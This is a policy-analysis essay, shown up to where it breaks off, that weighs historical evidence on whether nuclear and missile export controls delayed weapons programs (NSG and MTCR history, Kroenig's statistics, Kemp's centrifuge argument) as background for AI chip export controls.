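# Did denying technology delay nuclear and missile programs? The evidence, and what it implies for AI chips

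## What suppliers withheld and what counts as delay

Supply-side denial is the practice of withholding materials, equipment or know-how from another country's weapons program. Governments do it by keeping technology secret, refusing export licences and pressing other sellers to refuse as well. The United States began by keeping its own nuclear technology secret after 1945, and several dozen states have since joined arrangements that cover nuclear goods and missiles. Few officials expected such controls to stop a determined government for good. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study for the US Congress, makes the usual case for them, which is that they make a weapon harder and more expensive to build and so may allow more time for diplomacy and other measures. The United States now restricts exports of advanced AI chips in the hope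 of gaining time in a similar way. It is hard to establish whether the nuclear and missile controls did gain time, and how much.

### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, in practice either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that a uranium weapon requires, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the uranium-235 share. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 percent upward, and weapons programs usually aim for about 90 percent. Enrichment is the main barrier on the uranium route because the two isotopes have very similar chemical and physical properties, which makes them difficult and expensive to separate (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Fissile Materials Basics*, 2009). The most common tool today is the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates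 slightly heavier atoms from lighter ones. Each machine raises the uranium-235 share only a little, so a plant links many of them in a cascade.

Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a state makes it by irradiating uranium in a reactor and then extracts it chemically from the spent fuel, a step known as reprocessing. This separation is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements. But the state first needs a suitable reactor, and spent fuel is so radioactive that reprocessing requires heavy shielding and remote-handling equipment.

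On either route, the major technical barrier is obtaining the fissile material, while most states could design an early type of bomb, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2001). The Office of Technology Assessment took the same view, adding that smaller and more powerful designs require further infusions of technology. Most of the time and effort of enrichment goes into reaching the 3 to 5 percent that ordinary power reactors use, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* notes that a country able to enrich at all is often only months away from enough material for a weapon. So most of the delay that suppliers can hope for comes before a country's first plant works.

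The two control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a club of nuclear exporters, give a fair inventory of what suppliers can withhold. One covers goods made for nuclear use: nuclear material, reactors, plants for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water, and the related technology. The other covers dual-use items, which also have ordinary industrial uses. Inverters, for example, are electrical devices that run lifts, and certain types also suit centrifuges. Suppliers can also refuse training and advice, and with them the tacit knowledge that people gain only by practice. They can't control a country's own ore, its own engineers or the competence of the people who manage them.

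### The controls and their gaps

The United States kept atomic technology classified until President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech of 1953. According to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025), a history drawn largely from British archives, US officials then declassified information and commercial exports gradually began. One of the first large transfers was a research reactor that Canada sent to India. It came without safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether civilian material stays civilian, partly because the deal predated the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries them out.

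Centrifuges were an exception to the new openness. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three small ones from a West German firm, but the Allied authorities that still governed West Germany refused. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, traces the refusal to the State Department, which thought the sale was against US interests. By 1960 American officials understood the risk better. Engineers at Union Carbide, the contractor that ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, estimated that an advanced industrial country such as Sweden could be producing highly enriched uranium with centrifuges in about five years. They thought a country like Brazil or Israel would need about six and a half years to reach a weapons capability, and one like Cuba or Egypt would need about eight years and help from an industrial state. The United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1960 and 1961 to classify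 their centrifuge research. John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that it would stay secret but thought the attempt "worth trying." British experts objected that enough was already public for somebody to build inefficient but workable centrifuges.

Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force from 1970, bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing it, to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. From 1971 a committee of suppliers led by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger worked out which goods that phrase covered. Their list became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards. France, India and Pakistan had not signed the treaty.

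In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it had built with Canadian and American technology. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, responded by calling together the main exporters, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. This group became the NSG. To bring the French in, Kissinger promised that it would act only by consensus, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. The members agreed fairly quickly on guidelines, which fifteen governments published through the IAEA in 1978. Importers had to promise not to make explosives, to protect the material physically and to ask before passing goods on, and suppliers were to show restraint over enrichment and reprocessing. But the consensus rule meant that France could keep out full-scope safeguards,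 which would have required inspection of everything nuclear in the importing country, not only the item sold. The members also did not settle what to do about dual-use goods. After September 1977 the full group did not meet again until March 1991.

In 1987 the G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which mainly targets rockets and drones able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. According to the MTCR, member countries should almost always refuse to export such systems and may never export the factories that make them. The founders were concerned with missiles for nuclear warheads, and new guidelines in January 1993 added those for chemical and biological warheads (Ozga 1994). Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* reports that when the United States relaxed its export rules for drones in August 2026, it still kept the MTCR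 controls on anything above the 500-kilogram, 300-kilometre threshold.

The exposure of Iraq's secret nuclear program in 1991 revived the NSG. Iraq had belonged to the NPT throughout, and much of its effort had gone into buying dual-use goods that no guideline covered and using them to build equipment on the trigger list. In Warsaw in April 1992, the group's 27 members adopted a dual-use list, which NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* puts at 67 categories. They also made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, which France could now accept because it was joining the NPT. (Hibbs (2013), in *Strengthening Legitimacy and Political Will for Nuclear Trade Controls*, dates this condition to 1995, when an NPT conference endorsed it.) The MTCR in 2003 and the NSG in 2004 added "catch-all" rules for unlisted goods that an exporter has reason to think will end up in a weapons program. In 2008 the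 NSG loosened its rules by exempting India, which has never joined the NPT.

Neither regime is legally binding. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, each of the 48 participating governments decides on export licences under its own rules, then tells the others what it has refused so that they do not approve the same sale.

These dates matter for any test of whether denial worked, because denial meant very different things at different times. In 1965 it meant that four governments were keeping one technology secret. In 1980 it meant a trigger list that left out the goods Pakistan was buying, supplemented by whatever controls individual governments could persuade each other to apply. Most exporters began checking the same dual-use goods against the same list only after 1992. A purchase that went through in 1980 is therefore evidence about how well the rules of 1980 worked. Stewart thinks that if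 the NSG had kept meeting, it would probably have coordinated controls on the dual-use goods that Pakistan and Iraq were seeking. He may well be right, but this is a claim about what would have happened under different conditions, as is every claim about delay.

### Delay, and why nobody can observe it

Delay is the time between the date when a program reached some milestone and the date when it would have reached it without the denial:

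delay = (actual date) − (date without denial)

Historians can often find the date when a state reached a capability, but they can only estimate when it would have done so without the denial. Suppose that suppliers refuse a state certain parts in 1975 and that it first produces enough uranium for a bomb in 1985. If it would have succeeded in 1981 with the parts, the refusal delayed it by four years. If its engineers would have needed until 1985 anyway because they had chosen a poor design, the refusal caused no delay. The refusal could even have sped up the program, if it alarmed the government so much that it doubled the budget.

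The Office of Technology Assessment rightly asked "how much cheaper and how much shorter" weapons programs would be if these goods were traded freely, but could answer only that it varies widely with the country and the weapon. To estimate when a program would have succeeded had it received the technology, one can compare it with similar programs that did get help, search its records for what the engineers were waiting for, or use a forecast made at the time, such as Union Carbide's. These are all informed guesses, and they can disagree. A refusal may cause little delay, as the Brazilian case shows. Burr points out that the three centrifuges had so little capacity that they would have needed many years to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Had the Allies approved the sale, Brazil would have been little closer to a weapon, apart from what its chemists learned by running the machines.

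Delaying part of a weapons program may not delay the program as a whole. Some tasks cannot start until others end, and the longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, sets the earliest possible finish. A task off that path has slack, meaning it can slip by some amount before other tasks have to wait for it. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown et al., 2009) gives an abstract example with six tasks. Interfering with any one of the five tasks on the critical path delays the whole project by two weeks. Interfering with the sixth delays that task by six weeks, but it has two weeks of slack, so the project finishes four weeks late. The best target in this example is therefore a task that was not originally on the critical path.

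If a state needs ten years to make its fissile material, export controls that hold up another component for three of those years probably don't delay the program. Delay is most likely in enrichment and reprocessing, because the rest of the program is usually waiting for the material. When a supplier drops out, managers also rearrange the work and may turn to another seller or method. So if an engineer complains that a part arrived two years late, the supplier's refusal delayed the program by at most two years, unless the wait also set back something else.

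Denying technology may make a program take longer, cost more, or end, and these outcomes should be assessed separately. A rich or determined government can avoid a delay by spending more. The Office of Technology Assessment listed the burdens that even leaky controls impose on a buyer, who has to find an unscrupulous seller, may not get the quantities he needs, may go without spare parts and servicing, and may have to use a more expensive way of making the material. Any illicit order may also alert the exporting states. That warning is valuable, but it is not delay, and anyone who defends controls on that basis should say so. Claims that a program ended need the most care, because a country may lose one route to a weapon and continue on another. The same study reports that Pakistan had to give up its effort to produce plutonium when outside help ended. Its uranium program continued.

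Statistical studies try to get around the problem of the missing date by comparing many countries at once. Selection effects distort these comparisons because the states that suppliers deny, or help, already differ from the rest. The Nuclear Suppliers Group reports that almost all its members' refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programs outside safeguards. Suppose suppliers deny ten such countries, of which four build a bomb, and freely serve a hundred others, of which one does. A naive comparison would make denial look like a cause of nuclear weapons, when the difference arose only because suppliers had correctly judged which countries to suspect.

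The bias can also run the other way and make denial look more effective than it was. If suppliers mostly refuse poor countries with little industry, those countries' programs will be slow whatever anyone sells them. Similarly, help can look more effective than it was, since a government may help an ally because the ally is already committed to a weapon and close to getting one. The figures also leave out states that never began a program because they expected a refusal. If controls discouraged these states, that may be the largest effect of the controls, but it leaves almost no evidence.

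Much depends on a date that nobody can observe, and scholars have interpreted the same programs in three different ways. One view is that foreign help is decisive. A Carnegie Endowment (2010) event on the work of Matthew Kroenig and David Albright started from the premise that states pursuing nuclear weapons rarely create programs on their own. Another view is that the technology is within reach anyway, so policymakers rely too heavily on restricting its sale, as R. Scott Kemp argued in a paper that Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported. A third view is that slow programs were badly run. If so, suppliers have been taking credit for delays that mismanagement caused.

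## The view that foreign help decides who gets the bomb

If few states can build a nuclear weapon alone, the states that already know how have great influence over which others succeed. The Office of Technology Assessment took a cautious version of this view in 1994, when it told Congress that export controls could delay a weapons program but not completely block it. The length of the delay would depend on the weapon, the buyer, how many ordinary uses the goods had, and how well exporting governments cooperated and enforced their rules. The office thought controls were more likely to work against nuclear weapons than against chemical or biological ones, because fissile material is hard to make. Even South Africa, which devised an enrichment method that relied less on imports, had clandestine help from abroad.

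A stronger version of the view is that foreign help largely determines who gets the bomb at all. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig makes the fullest case for it in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), where he gives reasons why help should matter and tests statistically whether it does.

### What a supplier provides

The most obvious thing a supplier can provide is a working design. Plans for enrichment plants and more advanced weapons are not public, so a state without help has to develop its own instead of copying a proven one. Kroenig thinks that Pakistan, for example, would have struggled to design its weapon without Chinese plans.

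Help also reduces trial and error, because a supplier can send both equipment and people with the necessary tacit knowledge. When China helped Pakistan with enrichment in the early 1980s, its technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. Iraq, by contrast, spent the 1980s trying one enrichment method after another, mostly without success.

Foreign help can also make a nuclear program cheaper. A state that starts from nothing has to pay for materials, factories and a trained workforce, whereas suppliers have often charged little or nothing because they wanted the recipient to succeed. From 1958 to 1960 the Soviet Union "loaned" China key parts for an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland.

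The last advantage is political. A slow program gives its opponents time to threaten, sanction or bomb it, as Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981. A state that imports its main facilities may be close to a weapon before anyone can react. American officials opposed an Israeli bomb, but by the time their intelligence agencies understood how much France had helped, they had few options left. This mechanism best fits the official case for export controls, because if help shortens the period in which other governments can intervene, refusing help should lengthen it.

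Israel is the best example for this view. In 1958 it had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers watch French tests. By 1967 Israel could assemble its first weapon. Egypt asked the Soviet Union for help in the 1960s, then China, and both refused. Egypt still has no nuclear weapons. Kroenig sees much of the history of proliferation as a chain of such help, in which the Soviet Union helped China, China helped Pakistan, and Pakistan's Khan network supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

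China's own case supports this view less clearly. Soviet help ended in 1960, and China worked without its supplier for four years before testing its first weapon in 1964. The Soviet parts and training may well have saved China years, but withdrawing help partway through did not stop the program.

### Counting the cases

An author who wants to show that foreign help matters can pick cases that fit, such as Israel and Egypt. To avoid this, Kroenig assembled data on every state for every year from 1945 to 2000, counting Brazil in 1979 and Brazil in 1980 as separate observations.

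He defines sensitive nuclear assistance as help with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help in building enrichment or reprocessing plants that could produce such material. He excludes help with reactors, uranium mining, scientific exchanges and missiles. He required at least two sources for each case and counted a state as a recipient from the time it first received such help. He dates a state's acquisition of the bomb to its first nuclear explosion or, if it didn't test at once, to when it first assembled a weapon that it could deliver. Twelve states qualified as recipients.

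| Recipient | First sensitive help | Supplier | First weapon by 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | 1967 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | none |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | 1990 |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | none |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | none |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | none |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | none |
| Iran | 1984–1995 | China, Pakistan | none |
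| Algeria | 1986 | China | none |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | none |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | none (tested in 2006) |

Nine states acquired nuclear weapons in this period. China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive help, while the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, India and South Africa had not. Help was neither necessary nor sufficient, but countries that received it acquired the bomb at a much higher rate: three of 12 did so, compared with six of the other 144 countries in the sample.

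### From a coefficient to a hazard

That raw comparison takes no account of when help arrived, or of the fact that recipients were on average richer and in more danger than other states. Kroenig used a Cox proportional-hazards model, a statistical method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. The hazard is the chance that an event happens in a given year to someone to whom it has not happened yet. Here the event is getting the bomb. The model is

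hazard in year *t* = (baseline hazard in year *t*) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where each *x* is a characteristic of the country, such as whether it has received sensitive help (1 if yes, 0 if no), and each *b* is a coefficient estimated from the data. If a state receives help, its *x* goes from 0 to 1, which multiplies its hazard by e^b. In Kroenig's main model the coefficient on help is 2.093. Since e^2.093 is about 8.11, a recipient's hazard is 8.11 times that of an otherwise similar state. That is the same as saying it is 711 percent higher, because an increase of 100 percent is already a doubling.

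He estimated the effect in several ways. The ranges in the last column follow from his published standard errors.

| Comparison | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states, no other factors considered | 3.323 | 27.7 | 4.3 to 179 |
| All states, controlling for other factors | 2.093 | 8.1 | 2.3 to 28 |
| Only the 18 states with weapons programs | 1.478 | 4.4 | 1.1 to 17 |
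| Matched sample | 2.552 | 12.8 | 1.7 to 96 |

The controls in the second row include income, industry, military rivalries, alliance with a nuclear power, democracy and trade. The third row compares only states that were trying to build a weapon, and the increase in hazard drops again, to 338 percent. This figure is the most relevant to export controls, because a government that refuses to sell centrifuge parts is usually worried about a state that already has a program. It is also the least certain of the first three, and at the bottom of its range help makes hardly any difference.

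Kroenig tries to deal with the selection effect by matching each country-year of a recipient with a similar country-year from a non-recipient. Before matching, 75 percent of the recipients' country-years were above his industrial threshold, against 23 percent of the others. After matching, the figures were 75 and 73 percent. The estimated effect of help was larger after matching. Kroenig puts it at an increase of more than 1,200 percent, although the published coefficient works out at 1,183 percent. He infers that ignoring the selection effect had, if anything, led him to underestimate how much help matters. But the range for this estimate runs from less than a doubling to a ratio near 100, so it can't show that the effect is larger than the earlier estimate of 711 percent.

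In the same models, a state that makes its own steel and has more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity has a hazard of getting the bomb about 30 times that of a state below this threshold. That is several times the effect of foreign help. Kroenig accepts this, since his thesis is that states get the bomb when they are able to, whether the ability comes from home or abroad. But it is a problem for the view that suppliers decide who gets the bomb, because they can't withhold a steel industry that a country already has.

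### Turning the ratio into years

Converting these ratios into a delay requires assumptions about the yearly chance of getting the bomb. Suppose that a state with a weapons program and no foreign help has a 3 percent chance each year, and that this chance never changes. The average wait is then 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33.3 years. Help multiplies the chance by 4.4, to 13.2 percent, which cuts the average wait to 1 ÷ 0.132, or about 7.6 years. On these assumptions, refusing help would appear to delay the bomb by about 26 years.

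The 3 percent baseline is invented, so this delay shouldn't be quoted as a measurement. With a 10 percent baseline, help would have cut the wait from 10 years to a little over 2, and refusal would seem to cause a delay of fewer than 8 years. Kroenig's study estimates how much help multiplies the hazard but not the hazard without it, so we can't use it to tell which baseline is closer to the truth. The multiplier is uncertain too. With a 3 percent baseline, help would cut the 33-year wait to about 30 years at the low end of the multiplier's 95 percent range, and to about 2 at the high end.

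A more basic problem is that the hazard ratio mixes two effects of help: making a state more likely to get the bomb and getting it there sooner. Suppose ten states receive help and eight of them build a bomb, each in its tenth year. Ten other states receive no help. Four of them build a bomb, also in the tenth year, and the other six never do. The hazard in the tenth year is 80 percent in the helped group and 40 percent in the other, so the hazard ratio is 2. Help made success more likely, but no state that succeeded did so any sooner because of it. A government trying to prevent proliferation would care about the likelihood of success at least as much as about delay.

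The time from first sensitive help to a weapon varied widely. By Kroenig's dates, it was six years for China, eight for Israel and sixteen for Pakistan. Japan still hadn't built one by 2000, 29 years after its first sensitive help, and the obvious explanation is that it didn't want to.

### Three countries

Although the sample has 5,901 country-years, the estimate in a Cox model depends only on the years in which some state got the bomb. For each of those years, the method compares the state that succeeded with all those that had not yet done so. The dataset has at most nine such years, and only three of them involve a state that had received help.

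Kroenig checked how much the result depended on those three. Help still had a statistically significant effect when he dropped China, Israel or Pakistan one at a time, but not when he dropped any two together. He says in a footnote that this is not very surprising, because only one successful recipient is then left. That is a fair defence of his procedure, since no method could find much with one case. But the finding is only as reliable as our understanding of three programs, and anyone who thinks that two of them would have succeeded just as soon without help has little reason to believe the hazard ratio.

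### Who gets help

In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig found that the strategic characteristics of potential suppliers matter most in deciding who gets sensitive nuclear help. States are more likely to help a country that shares an enemy with them, and less likely to help one much weaker than they are. A country with a dangerous enemy also has more reason to want a bomb, so the enemy may account for some of the apparent effect of the help.

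Controlling for this is hard. Kroenig measures military danger by whether a state is involved in at least one enduring rivalry, which puts Israel in 1959 in the same category as any country with a long-running dispute. He also has no measure of how determined a government was, how much money it set aside or how good its managers were. Matching can't remove differences that the data don't record, so it won't fix the problem if committed governments look harder for suppliers and suppliers prefer committed governments. Still, nine of the twelve recipients had no bomb by 2000, which makes it less plausible that suppliers were only backing states that were about to succeed anyway, although several of the nine may not have been trying to build one.

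The larger problem with using Kroenig's study to judge export controls is that it measures help, not refusal. His comparison group includes Egypt, during the years when Moscow and Beijing had refused to help it, and many countries that never asked for help. Measuring the effect of denial would require comparing states that asked for help and got it with states that asked and were refused.

Kroenig's list of suppliers also suggests a limit on what export controls can do, even if he is right. All of the suppliers are governments, and at a 2010 event on his work the Carnegie Endowment singled out states as especially worrying because they can undermine export controls. France and West Germany had both accepted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1978 call for restraint over enrichment and reprocessing, yet Kroenig dates West Germany's first sensitive help to Brazil to 1979 and France's to Egypt to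 1980. His evidence therefore supports persuading governments not to help at least as much as it supports policing what firms export.

### Disputed codings

It is often hard to say whether a state received help. Kroenig uses Egypt as his example of a state that nobody would help, yet his own table lists it as receiving French help with reprocessing. He uses Iraq to show how hard it is to enrich uranium alone, but the table lists it as receiving Italian help with reprocessing. The table omits South Africa, despite the clandestine help that the Office of Technology Assessment reported. It also omits India because Kroenig doesn't count reactors, although India built its 1974 device with Canadian and American technology. Kroenig acknowledges that the line between sensitive and other help is often fuzzy.

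Most of these choices probably weaken his result. Counting Egypt as a state that was refused help would remove a failure from the recipients, and counting South Africa as a recipient would add a success. North Korea's 2006 test would add another if the data extended that far. India is harder to judge, because a rule that counted its reactors would also count those of many countries that never built a bomb. When Kroenig tested help with reactors separately, it was associated with a lower risk of acquisition. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) reaches the opposite conclusion about civilian cooperation. *Supply to Deny* argues that this kind of research has overshadowed how nuclear supply has strengthened nonproliferation.

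Program dates are also uncertain. In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, a review published in the same journal issue as Kroenig's study, Montgomery and Sagan (2009) complained that the start and end dates of nuclear programs are ambiguous and that researchers rarely test their findings enough against other plausible dates. They also objected to poor proxies and to datasets chosen for convenience. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* notes that governments hide these programs and that, with so few successes in the data, recoding a handful of events can change a study's substantive findings.

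Kroenig did test his result, and it held when he tried other acquisition dates, removed his control variables one at a time and used other statistical models. But the checks he describes do not include varying which states count as recipients, where his coding seems most open to dispute. Some later researchers routinely try rival datasets. The online appendix for *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, for instance, repeats that study's analysis with an alternative set of codings by the scholar Philipp Bleek.

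The proxies are worse in studies that try to measure which states *could* build a bomb. Direct data on nuclear engineers and explosives specialists are scarce, so researchers have treated three years of running a research reactor as evidence that a state had the engineers, and a car and radio industry as evidence that it had the specialists. Using such measures, and assuming that any state could get uranium, the political scientist Richard Stoll counted 48 states with a latent capability in 1992. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, points out that a later version of the data, by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, puts Trinidad and Tobago closer to a nuclear weapon in 2001 than North Korea, which had already separated plutonium and was five years from its first test. The same data show South Africa without the full capability to build a weapon, although it had built six.

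This failure helps Kroenig's argument more than it hurts it. Some scholars had cited the long list of "capable" states as proof that the technology had already spread and that restricting it was pointless. Sagan replies that the list never counted the states that could make highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Kroenig's variable has problems, but it does record help with the plants that make these materials. His result is still partly exposed to the problem, because he used Jo and Gartzke's data to decide which 18 states had weapons programs, and the 338 percent figure depends on that decision.

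### Does any of it predict?

Bell (2016) ran a broader test in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, using three methods to examine 31 variables that earlier researchers had called significant causes of proliferation. Extreme bounds analysis re-estimates a variable's effect with many different combinations of the others to see whether the effect persists. Cross-validation fits a model to some of the cases and uses it to predict the rest. Random forests, a machine-learning method, split the data repeatedly to find patterns that a simple formula would miss. Only a minority of the variables strongly explained who had sought or built weapons, and even fewer improved predictions.

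Bell's result should lower confidence in precise figures such as 711 percent, but it doesn't show that foreign help is unimportant. So few countries have acquired the bomb that a factor could matter a great deal in Israel and Pakistan and still do little to improve predictions across 156 countries. In their reply, *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, Solingen and Malnight (2023) agree with most of Bell's criticism and with his view that weak correlations don't prove a variable has no effect. They add that many variables are poor measures of the concepts they represent.

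Kroenig found no link between a country's trade as a share of its economy and its chance of getting the bomb, and he gave such measures of demand a modest role. Solingen and Malnight argue that one can't tell from trade figures whether a country's leaders are trying to join the world economy. One of their examples is South Korea, which President Park Chung-hee committed to that course in 1964, when its trade was still very low. In their account, decisions since the 1970s to give up nuclear weapons are strongly associated with leaders' decisions to join the world economy. If they are right, Kroenig may have found that ability matters more than desire partly because he could measure industrial capacity, such as steel plants, better than leaders' political aims.

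### What would settle the matter

A better study would list every occasion on which a government with a weapons program asked for help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design, and record whether the supplier agreed. It would then measure how long the program took to make enough fissile material for one weapon. Making that much material is a better milestone than the first nuclear test, which a government can postpone for political reasons. Pakistan assembled a weapon in 1990, by Kroenig's dating, but did not test one until 1998.

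The most useful cases would be those in which a supplier withdrew for reasons unrelated to how well the program was going. The end of Soviet help to China in 1960 is a candidate, since it followed a political quarrel between the two governments. If programs that lost a supplier in this way made their fissile material about as quickly as programs that kept one, foreign help would not be decisive, whatever the hazard ratio. If they took many more years, that would support the view. Each program's own records would also help show whether the missing parts were what held up its engineers. Solingen and Malnight similarly recommend comparing all or most of the cases in detail and explicitly testing rival explanations. There are probably too few supplier withdrawals of this kind to estimate the delay more precisely than as a range of years.

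## The view that centrifuges can be built without foreign help

Kroenig found that states with foreign help got the bomb at a higher rate, but we can't tell from his data whether they could have managed alone. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former science adviser at the US State Department, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign assistance or any material that export controls could restrict. If he is right, a supplier who refuses to sell centrifuge technology is withholding something that almost any buyer could make at home.

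### Kemp's case

Enrichment's reputation for difficulty dates from the 1940s. K-25, the American plant that opened at the end of the wartime bomb project, enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through membranes. It covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people and used three times as much electricity as Detroit. In a 2025 lecture at MIT, Kemp said that a centrifuge plant of the same capacity would now fit in a school gymnasium and use about as much power as an office block. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes his estimate that a plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year might need a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians, and cost as little as $20 million.

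Kemp's explanation is that states have advanced while centrifuge technology has stood still. The tools a centrifuge builder needed were state of the art in the 1950s and are ordinary now. In *3 Questions*, a 2014 interview with MIT News, he said that technology was once a barrier but that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. If those dates are right, it had already gone when the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its dual-use list in 1992.

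Kemp would keep export controls. According to Nextgov, he thinks they still help to stop the spread of higher-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. He also accepts that a state has to know how to run a research program, and that Libya's own institutions, and possibly Iraq's, seem to have held back their programs. Controls can make such weaknesses worse. But he would put more effort into addressing the threats and the desire for status that make governments want a bomb. In *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a 2014 volume with a chapter by Kemp, Sokolski accepts that basic centrifuges are affordable and easy to hide, yet he wants stricter rules for civilian nuclear power.

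### Counting the programs

Kemp's cases are centrifuge programs, whether or not their owners wanted a bomb. He studied the history of 21 of them and, with colleagues, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. (The article's abstract refers to twenty countries, so perhaps one country had two programs.)

Nextgov reported that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources." Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA who largely agrees with Kemp, counts 13 of the 20 states in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* as having built enrichment facilities without outside help, and adds that several others could have done so. The two figures measure different things, since a country could have used a small, low-budget team with a foreign adviser, or a large, expensive team without one.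 Neither figure shows how many countries succeeded while suppliers were trying to stop them.

Italy and Sweden were among the countries that worked independently. Sweden's success is no surprise, because Union Carbide had cited it in 1960 as a country that could build a plant quickly. Programs in the 1970s, before the dual-use list, could also buy much ordinary industrial equipment openly. Testing Kemp's claim about "nearly all states" requires looking at what poorer countries can do under controls. Oelrich and Barzashka, in *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, make the more modest claim that even moderately advanced nations can build and operate centrifuges, and the list of successes supports that claim better.

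In his 2025 lecture, Kemp said that countries had needed about 24 months on average to go from nothing to a centrifuge technology that was ready to be turned into a plant. He meant a plant good enough for making a bomb, not for selling fuel. His favourite example is Australia, the slowest program on record, which took about six years to develop a working technology. It never had more than six engineers, who had general mechanical experience but had never worked on enrichment.

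Kemp also describes a Union Carbide team of at most 15 people who, within 15 months, learned to make every centrifuge component themselves, then designed and ran a cascade. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) summarises his account. The case is good evidence that a small team can do the work, but poor evidence that it can do so without foreign help, because the team drew on a Soviet design. The US Atomic Energy Commission had obtained the design from Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union. The commission brought him to Washington in 1957 and then paid him to reproduce his work at the University of Virginia, where he spent about two years before Union Carbide's project began.

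The Americans used at most about 19 person-years of labour (15 people for 15 months), and the other team used at most 36 (six people for six years). The Americans got further, to a running cascade, with roughly half the labour. Their employer was also experienced, so Zippe's tacit knowledge doesn't fully explain the difference. But a foreigner who has already built the machine is among the most valuable forms of help, and whether a program counts as unaided depends on whether people like him count as foreign help.

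### What American officials expected

Kemp cites formerly secret American and British studies to support his view. Algie Wells, who directed the commission's international division, wrote in February 1960 that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop centrifuges. Union Carbide's engineers concluded the same month that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult to build", although a newcomer would still have to solve some hard problems. In 1964, after the company's own team had succeeded, its engineers revised their estimates of how long a country would need to build a plant that could make enough uranium for a weapon.

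| Type of country, with Union Carbide's examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of US work | 1964 estimate, with knowledge of US work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced industry (Sweden, West Germany) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Limited industry (Brazil, Israel) | 6.5 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Little industry (Egypt, Cuba, Pakistan) | 8 years, with help from an industrial state | could not do it alone | about 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

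The difference between the last two columns is the engineers' estimate of how long secrecy could delay a country. It is about three years for a country like Sweden and two for one like Brazil. Countries in the middle row would also have to import some hardware, so denying it to them might have delayed them further. For countries in the bottom row the estimate is open-ended, because they would not succeed without help.

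Critics of controls can cite the finding that even Egypt could have a plant in eight or nine years, and that hiding it "should present no problem," but the conditions attached to that finding can support the view that foreign help is decisive. Pakistan, which was in the bottom row in 1964, got its plant with foreign help, using centrifuge designs that Khan took from the Netherlands.

The disagreement is over whether the rows and columns still apply. Jenkins says that the necessary information has long been public, which would put every country in the last column. Kemp says that industrial skill has spread, which would leave hardly any country in the bottom row. Both claims are plausible, and Union Carbide's engineers could not have known either in 1964. But even if both are true, the engineers' forecast for an advanced country that knew about American work was five years, not two.

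### From a working machine to a working plant

Much of that gap arises because the figures cover different periods. Kemp's average of 24 months ends when the research is done, and he said it doesn't include "building the whole plant." Union Carbide's estimates run until the plant can make enough uranium for a weapon. If both are about right, most of the time is spent after the research is done.

That stage involves different skills. A program has to make many copies of its machine to the same standard, connect them in a cascade and keep the cascade running. In 1960 Union Carbide's engineers knew of nobody who had run even two connected centrifuges, and they said the cascade would account for an important part of the time a newcomer would need. The wartime bomb project had already abandoned centrifuges because they could not run for long without failing.

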